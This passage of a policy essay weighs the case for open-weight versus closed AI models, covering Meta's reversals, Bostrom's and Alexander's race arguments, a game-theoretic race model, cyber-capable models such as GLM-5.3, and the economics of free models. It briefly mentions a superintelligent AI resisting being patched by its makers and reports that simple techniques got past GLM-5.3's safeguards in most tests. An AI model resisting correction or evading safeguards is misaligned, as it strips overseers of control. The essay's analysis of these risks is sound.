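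Liang also had less reason to worry about the cost in 2024, because his hedge fund paid the bills and he had no plans to raise money. In May 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, in a round of 50 billion yuan of which Liang supplied 40%, according to The Low Down. The Low Down also published parts of a transcript of his meeting with investors, which Liang has not confirmed. In it he still doubts that model companies can keep most of the profit from AI, because only "time and cost" separate them. He seems to view secrecy as he did before the investors arrived, though his view has little to do with benefiting humanity. In the transcript he says DeepSeek builds models first of all to be useful to itself, so that it can develop the next version faster.

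Lambert cares more about the public benefit. He believes that openness produced much of the recent progress in AI, and that the United States is losing its hold on the science by closing its models. Google's transformer paper is good evidence for the first claim. He says he also built open models to stand out, because he wasn't an AI insider when he started working on language models.

The evidence on recruitment is mixed. Openness helped OpenAI to hire in 2015, as its founders had hoped, and Lambert's account suggests that it still attracts people who have no way into the closed labs. But OpenAI didn't run out of researchers when it stopped publishing its best work. Meta was the most open of the big American companies, and in 2025 it still had to spend enormous sums to staff its new Superintelligence Labs, hiring many people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Pay and computing power appear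 to matter at least as much to top researchers as the freedom to publish.

### Users who cannot be cut off

In the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. The government imposed the controls after the White House flagged a security vulnerability, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Businesses that depended on the models had to wait or find a substitute. A government could also forbid people to use an open-weight model, but it could not switch off the copies on their own machines.

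The letter's signatories worry more about ordinary commercial dependence. A company that spends years fitting its work around one provider's model may find it hard to leave when the price rises. If it has the weights, it can change hosts or run the model itself. Zuckerberg's 2024 essay drew on Meta's frustration with Apple, whose rules limit what Meta can offer on iPhones. He didn't want Meta's AI to depend on another company in the same way.

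This is the most secure of the four arguments, because it requires only that users have a copy of the model and something to run it on. But a copy protects only their access to the model they have today, and models go out of date within months. American companies release open models voluntarily and one at a time, so developers can't count on a successor. The Manhattan Institute paper gives this as a main reason why developers choose Chinese models. For example, Meta's new model in April 2026 was closed, although Llama users' existing copies still worked.

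### Meta's changes of course

Meta has argued for openness for years but also abandoned it for a time, so its record is a good test of how far such arguments guide a company. In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg claimed that open release would spread power and make AI safer. He also gave business reasons. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so it lost no revenue by giving them away, and he expected outside developers to improve Llama in ways that Meta could use. That April, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

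In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would bring new risks. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, though Zuckerberg said then that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access to its models for the first time, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Part of the 2024 business case no longer held, because free weights could now take customers from a Meta product.

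Meta returned to open weights within weeks. In August it released the small Muse Glimmer models, and Zuckerberg promised in a new essay to "resume releasing some open source models soon." Muse Spark Open followed in October, just after Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, cited security and performance.

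Zuckerberg's stated reasons changed much less than Meta's releases did. His 2026 essay repeats the claims about power and security at greater length and puts more weight on competition with China. His caution in 2025 only restated what he had told Patel. Danger is a poor explanation for the closed launch in April, because six months later Meta gave away the weights of a later version of the same model. Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training first, and Zuckerberg implies in his essay that the new lab needed time to get "up and running." Either could explain a delay, but not why Meta started selling access in the meantime.

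In 2024 Meta's Llama was among the best open models and not far behind the closed ones. By 2026 Meta trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that it might be trying to regain momentum and reassure investors. Its competition among American open models was much weaker. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta could lead the American open models with a model well behind the best closed ones. The licence's revenue limit for companies that resell access also protects Meta's new business.

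Meta's behavior therefore fits its commercial position better than it fits any change in Zuckerberg's beliefs. He may well be sincere about spreading power, but Meta has followed that principle most fully when it had the least to lose commercially. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss.

Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases. The directors could use those criteria to block a release, but not to require one. The leading labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under a proposal published by the Manhattan Institute, a lab would get the exemption only if it published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent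 risk evaluation.

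## The case for closing models as they grow more capable

Some people who accept much of the case for openness think it holds only while AI systems are weak. They would let labs share weak systems freely, because the benefits are large and most mistakes can be repaired, but they want the sharing to stop before a system can do irreversible damage. Sutskever took this view in his January 2016 email to Musk, which he wrote after reading an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

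### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander wrote *Should AI Be Open?* in the week after OpenAI's launch. He thought Altman and Musk were worried about the wrong person when they told Levy that many AIs in many hands could contain a "Dr. Evil" who misused one. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his own for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him enough of a lead to have time for safety work. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on, so "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace.

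The argument depends on two assumptions. One is a hard takeoff, in which an AI might go from being as smart as a cow to building a ring around the sun within a month. Alexander cites evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. The other assumption is that powerful AI is hard to control. Google can patch Google Maps if it directs a driver toward a cliff, but an AI smarter than its makers might resist being patched. Alexander grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many similar AIs, the main worry will be who controls them, and OpenAI's plan will make the most sense.

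Alexander found the dangers of monopoly much less frightening than extinction. He argued that Microsoft once seemed about to take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments can break up a company long before it rivals them. If an AI grew too quickly for a government to react, a scenario known as a hard takeoff, publishing the research would make the situation worse. He hardly considered the possibility that a government would use AI to repress its own people, which is close to what Amodei fears most today.

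Language models have improved through a long series of releases since 2015, which looks more like the slow case, though a faster phase could still come. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander by pointing to how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If Dr. Amoral needs a vast data center, published plans would help him little unless he is already rich. That reply works better for papers and code than for weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training.

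### Bostrom's separate verdicts

Bostrom (2016) raised a similar worry, more cautiously, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought nearly any increase in openness would do good in the near term, because ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy. He judged the long-term value of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who have it to use it for the common good.

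Openness makes the control problem harder by making the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom asks what happens if a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a long lead can wait, but one with a short lead might be overtaken by a less careful developer. Leads are now about that short, at least in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. A close race also discourages safety measures that slow an AI down, because a developer that is barely ahead can't accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

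How much this matters depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to want superintelligence, and any cures it brings, soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding extinction, even if that means delay.

Bostrom therefore gave a different verdict for each thing a lab might share.

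| What the lab shares | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early on, but likely to tighten the race near advanced AI |
| Data | Much the same as science and code, with privacy as an added concern |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | "Unambiguously good," if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
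| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome, because it builds trust between rivals |

Bostrom and Krakovna both left out model weights. Weights fit most naturally with source code, but releasing them narrows the gap between competitors more because it also saves the recipient the cost of training.

Bostrom saw a political benefit in openness, which makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize advanced AI. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, though Zuckerberg now expects them to. Developers who share code will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. Even if the AIs did balance one another, people might not benefit. Bostrom points out that competition among humans did little for the other hominid species. A world of many independent powers would also be in trouble if a weapon turned out to be cheap to make and very expensive to defend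 against.

Bostrom's verdict on science and code suggests that a lab should start open and close later. Whatever it publishes early will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so early openness has little downside. But Bostrom noticed that people want openness partly as a guarantee that nobody will keep AGI for themselves, and a lab that can close whenever it likes has given no such guarantee. The plan also relies on the lab to recognize the right moment to close, although it may have financial reasons to close sooner. OpenAI's history illustrates both problems.

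### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled the race mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

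Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, while capabilities may differ by much more.

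Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams choose full safety if that number is 1 or more.

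Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but it has to worry about the runner-up, which is behind by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and the runner-up gives up. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

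In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability *x*, and it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the most risk, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. Setting μ to 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
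| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities both choose full safety here. Knowledge can't make them safer, but a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, may have a reason to take more risk. More enmity between teams always raises the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless winner less likely.

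In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity (*e*) is low and capability matters little (low μ), teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 67% if the teams know each other's capability as well as their own, and 78% if each knows only its own.

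### What kind of openness the model covers

The model covers openness about capabilities, such as sharing test scores and progress reports. AI labs today publish scores with most of their releases, which puts them closer to the last column of the table than the first. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

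The model doesn't cover the release of papers, code or weights, because it treats each team's capability as fixed and doesn't let teams use each other's work. Sharing code would probably bring more teams near the front and narrow the gaps between them, and both changes raise the risk in the last column. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* makes this argument, warning that OpenAI's published results would create more close competitors to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to build trust, which would lower enmity and therefore the risk. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

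The model also leaves out shared safety methods. Each added bit of safety in the model slows a team by the same amount, whereas a good published method might make all the teams safer without slowing any of them. The race has only one round, with no regulator and no small accidents to learn from. The percentages therefore illustrate how knowledge can make a race more dangerous, but they don't estimate the risk of a real one.

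The model helps explain why Bostrom, who cites it, was torn about openness on capabilities. A government can't prepare for an AI it doesn't know about, but rivals who learn about the same AI may speed up. He mentions that some developers might disclose their capabilities only to chosen audiences. In the model, the harm comes from rivals' knowledge, so a lab could avoid much of it by reporting its progress to a regulator in confidence.

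### Weights that nobody can recall

A lab can release a closed model's weights later, but once it has released them, it can't take them back or monitor how people use them. This gives a lab reason to wait when it is unsure how dangerous a model is, even if the model is probably harmless.

Irreversibility also matters because the developer's safeguards may not remain in place once the weights are released. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be misused, and the model refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Z.ai can protect its own hosted service, but those protections don't apply when people run the weights on their own hardware. The US government's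 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was somewhat more favorable in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed."

Delaying a release also deprives people who could have used the model. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If a few companies or a government gained control of AGI, the rest of the world might find that as hard to undo as a release. The irreversibility argument for caution about releasing weights is therefore clearest while several closed labs compete and none dominates.

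A closed lab also can't stop others from releasing a similar model. Its caution may then delay such a release by only a few months, and the value of that delay depends on how people use the time.

### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Amodei accepts that open weights carry extra risk but rejects a ban. He set out his position in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The greater of the two fears he names is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This threat exists whether or not the government releases its weights, and the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret. To counter this threat, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale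 distillation.

Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these respects, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would only work if they were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI.

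The proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but its effect would depend on how testers evaluated them. If they tested a closed model with its filters on, and an open one as it would behave after a determined user had altered it, the open model would fail more often. This approach is reasonable because it reflects how people would use each model, and OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss before releasing it. But at the highest levels of ability, such a rule could keep open models off the market without a ban, and Anthropic would gain from that. Amodei responds that testing should determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

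### GLM-5.3

In 2026, Anthropic itself followed the pattern of closing late. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and describes this period as a head start before attackers had anything similar.

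It lasted less than five months. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find and exploit security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst quoted by Baptista and Chen believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai accepted part of the argument for caution, but it planned to release the weights after a pause, while OpenAI and Anthropic continue to restrict who can use their most capable hacking models.

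In an assessment published on September 29, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model too.

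Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI, the US government's evaluator, had also examined GLM-5.3 that month and rated its hacking ability above that of other open-weight models. The finding about safeguards covers only one developer, Z.ai, which could have made GLM-5.3 harder to misuse, so the result reflects its choices as well as the nature of open weights. However, whoever ran the model would control even strong safeguards. The tests also measured what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, not how much harm it has added.

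### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should measure the harm that open release adds, or its "marginal risk." They list the inability to withdraw or monitor a model among the distinctive features of open release, but they object to treating every harmful thing an open model can do as harm caused by its release. For example, a chatbot that repeats information about a virus from a library book adds little risk.

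In the test proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, an analyst first names a specific threat. The analyst then asks how much of that risk exists without open models, how well existing defenses deal with it, what evidence there is that open models add to it, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. When the researchers compared earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

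The release of GLM-5.3 offers a practical test of the idea. In October 2026 Lambert, who builds open models, pointed out that more than a month after the release there was little public evidence of much change. He also guessed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but thought existing trends would accelerate rather than harm suddenly jumping. "Black October," a wave of disclosures of critical security flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period ahead.

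The wave of disclosures doesn't settle the matter, because a defender using a closed model may have found any given flaw. Two months is also a short time to judge a permanent release.

The test has a weakness when developers release models one after another. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed in June with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody could still limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, one more open model adds little risk, but only because of earlier releases, each of which may have seemed to add little risk over the one before. An analyst who always compares a model with the last one could approve every step of a large increase in danger. Comparing each model with the situation a few years earlier would help. The test is also least useful for the first AGI, the case that worried Alexander, because it would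 be able to do things no existing tool could.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Even a large marginal risk might be worth accepting if open models helped defenders more than attackers, as the July 2026 letter's signatories suggest. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* makes the same claim and cites the attack on Hugging Face as a clear example of open models making defense easier. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can search their own code before releasing it and one repair can protect millions of users.

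A security fix protects users only once it reaches their computers, and publishing it can reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, using about $1,000 worth of computing, turned fixes Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser into a working attack before users had received them. It did so for six recent versions. Finding flaws faster would make this problem worse unless companies also deliver their updates faster.

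Lambert replies that an attack like this is only one step in a longer process, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website. He expects the software industry to adapt, with difficulty. That seems plausible for browsers, which can update themselves within days, but less so for old hospital equipment or factory controls, whose owners may rarely update them.

Defenders may fare much worse in biology than in software. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defense would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American program to produce Covid vaccines. He doesn't claim to know that attackers will have the advantage, and wants models tested before release to find out. By his reasoning, a lab that is right to release a model very good at finding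 software flaws could still be wrong to release one equally good at designing viruses.

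## The case that free models drain money from frontier research

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist," meaning that they slow AI's progress. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and Ball was surprised that people who want faster progress were so excited about such models.

### Ball's argument and the replies

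The argument is that free models force down the price of AI, because anyone can run them for the cost of the computing. Lower prices cut the labs' profit margins, which deters capital expenditure, mostly on data centers and chips, and so delays AGI.

Ball's employer, OpenAI, has a stake in this argument, having said since 2019 that it needs investors' money to build AGI. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales depended on frontier AI staying "scarce, indispensable and lucrative." But OpenAI doesn't officially oppose open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness." Lambert says Ball personally supports open models.

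Much of the angry response to Ball concerned a different remark, reported in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism." Lambert thought this remark was wrong but accepted the economic argument. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he writes that free models leave the labs with less profit to put into their next models, and that investors provide less money because they expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. He agrees that this would delay the most transformative AI, but he considers the delay "a net good for society" and doubts that it would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies.

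Other critics, including the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, replied that AI already has ample investment, that Linux moved investment elsewhere without ending it, and that chip and cloud companies gain from free models.

### Whether free models force prices down

Users of a free model pay for computing but not for the developer's markup. The best measurements of this saving come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue collected daily figures from OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with each model's scores on standard tests. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hundreds of competing models, so it records what people use and pay across the industry. It handles just under 1% of the market for AI sold through APIs.

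Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek's V3 model through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones (a token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

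Free models were therefore much cheaper, but they didn't necessarily force closed models' prices down. Prices within each family of models hardly moved over those months. Nagle and Yue think closed labs might have charged even more without free competitors, though they can't test this with their data.

By 2026 the best open models were less of a bargain. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. These prices understate K3's relative cost, because it uses a lot of tokens to reach an answer. *Kimi*, by the investment firm Wing, put K3's cost at $0.94 per test task, compared with $0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.31 for Grok 4.5, both closed models. Cheap closed models can put as much pressure on a rival's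 prices as free models can.

Thompson argues that a shortage of computing capacity is keeping prices up. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge far more than their running costs because customers want more than they can supply. Chinese developers face shortages too. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing K3. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Moonshot has also asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. If it succeeds, part of the developer's markup will return.

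While chips are scarce, the first step in Ball's argument is therefore weaker than it looks. It would become stronger if the data centers now under construction ended the shortage.

### How much business free models take

Closed models kept most customers in 2025 despite their higher prices. Open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in only 4% of the revenue. Among models with similar prices and test scores, customers used the open ones 63% to 88% less in most of Nagle and Yue's comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost about a tenth as much, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. The researchers suggest that customers may trust familiar brands, distrust foreign models or find switching troublesome.

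Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could save. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less, and calculated the bill if everyone had switched to it. The median saving was about 70%. They put the whole API market at $35.1 billion for 2025, and estimated the saving across it at $24.8 billion. Most of that would have been lost revenue for the closed labs, so Ball has good reason to worry about how much revenue they could lose to free models. However, the estimate depends on OpenRouter's customers being typical, closed labs not cutting their prices in response, and the open models' hosts having enough chips. It also leaves out chatbot subscriptions.

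A second calculation suggests that free models had taken little revenue from closed labs so far. If open models had disappeared, their users would have had to pay more for closed ones, adding 1% to 3.5% to total spending. Those users already accounted for 4% of spending, so closed labs were missing out on roughly 5% to 8% of the market. This doesn't include any price cuts the labs had already made to compete.

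Use of open models grew quickly over the following year. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports OpenRouter's figures for American users, and *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives similar figures from Vercel, which hosts websites and routes AI requests. But *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports a much smaller shift, based on Ramp's data on its business customers' spending.

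| Source | What it covers | Open models' position |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Tokens on OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% |
| Nagle and Yue | Revenue on OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 4% |
| Tan | Use by Americans on OpenRouter, August 2026 | 58%, up from 10% a year earlier |
| Gillin | Tokens through Vercel, August 2026 | 56%, up from 7% in December |
| Nolan | Share of AI-buying firms that pay for services hosting open models, July 2026 | 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January |

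Part of the difference comes from having different customers. Developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, while many large companies buy directly from a lab. Prices explain some of the rest. If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, as they did in 2025, their 58% of tokens would bring in less than a fifth of the money.

AT&T used open models for 20% of its AI work in May 2026 and 40% by September, Tan reports, and an executive said it was saving up to 80% on AI costs. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports smaller savings, with the cost of some tasks falling by as much as 56% and quality falling by 2%. AT&T relies on American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama, not Chinese ones. It aims to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat, so free models are limiting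 the labs' growth at AT&T rather than reducing their existing sales. That is still a serious problem for labs whose spending plans depend on growth.

Uber used up its annual AI budget in three months, then cut the cost of each AI session by 52%, according to the software engineer and writer Gergely in *The Pulse*. Its total AI costs have stayed flat since March even though its staff use AI much more. Open models seem to have helped the most, but Uber also stored and reused parts of its prompts and gave simple tasks to cheaper models.

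Others have replaced closed models directly. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it built on Qwen. Harvey, a legal software firm backed by OpenAI, built its latest model on K3. Pinterest's chief executive said its open models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that as of July open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and that new AI buyers were still choosing those labs. In August, AI spending fell 10% among the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data. Gergely thinks these businesses were probably getting the same work done more cheaply. One month of data can't show whether the fall will last or how much of it came from free models.

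### From lower prices to lower margins

The labs can survive lower prices if their running costs are lower than their competitors'. Thompson gives an example with three suppliers that can each make ten units of the same product, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want 25 units at $20, all three can charge about $20. The first supplier earns $10 on each unit, the second earns $5 and the third earns nothing. Thompson believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have among the lowest costs for frontier-quality work, which would put them in the first supplier's position. He also expects demand for AI to grow much faster than the cost of training it, which would let the labs earn less on each sale but more overall.

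The example holds only if the cheapest supplier cannot serve everyone and competitors cannot match its costs. If enough companies could host a good open model for $10 a unit, the price would fall towards $10 and the first supplier's profit would disappear. Unlike a lab, those companies would not have to recover the cost of training the model.

DeepSeek's accounts show that a developer can charge low prices, keep a high margin on each sale and still earn far too little to pay for frontier research. Nolan reports that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, so running the models cost less than a fifth of what customers paid. Yet the company as a whole took in only about $71 million and made a net loss larger than its revenue. Anthropic, by comparison, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

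Customers' reluctance to pay for the best model also limits margins, even when the alternative isn't free. Anthropic's Fable 5 was widely considered the most advanced model in the summer of 2026, but it accounted for only 11.4% of what businesses on Ramp spent with Anthropic. Kharazian concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. For most of them, the cheaper model was also Anthropic's.

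### From lower margins to less investment

The labs currently make no profit, so Lambert's point about them having less profit to reinvest matters little for now. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each lost at least $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, according to *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026). Investors cover these losses, so their expectations of the companies' future earnings matter more. Lower revenue now still increases the amount the labs have to raise.

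Most capital expenditure on AI comes from much richer companies. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. Google and Meta can pay for much of their share from advertising. This supports the reply that investment is already ample, though Bernstein and Cummings estimate that AI revenue would have to grow several times by 2030 to justify the spending.

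The cloud companies' deals with the labs also put the cloud companies at risk. Bernstein and Cummings warn that if much cheaper open models took the labs' customers, the cloud companies would rent out less computing and earn less from their stakes in the labs. This is the best support for the third link in Ball's chain, because it explains how thin margins at two labs could affect spending at companies many times richer.

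Critics reply that the money would move to the companies that supply chips and host open models, especially if cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. Investors have already put money into this part of the industry. The valuation of Fireworks, which hosts open models, rose from $4 billion to $17.5 billion in seven months, according to Wing. In 2026 Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion, and Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion.

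Linux fits this pattern. The free operating system took business from companies that sold their own systems for large computers, while IBM, Intel and later Amazon made a great deal of money from the hardware and services around it. But Linux is a better guide to total investment than to frontier research. Programmers could improve it a little at a time, and many worked for companies that needed it anyway. A frontier model requires an enormous training run before it earns anything. Spending on data centers that run existing open models doesn't fund that training, although a company could later use some of the same chips for it.

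Open developers also need funding for their research. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) models developers' choices using data from Hugging Face and estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the developer, so companies must be releasing models for longer-term reasons. Nvidia can expect to sell more chips, but a lab with no other business has to persuade investors to wait for returns.

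### From less investment to a later AGI

Less money would probably slow progress, but by less than the drop in funding. Moonshot built K3 with a small fraction of OpenAI's or Anthropic's resources, and reported that its new design and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability. Some of the ideas came from published research, including work that universities contributed to heavily. Openness can therefore speed up progress by spreading methods, even while it reduces the labs' income.

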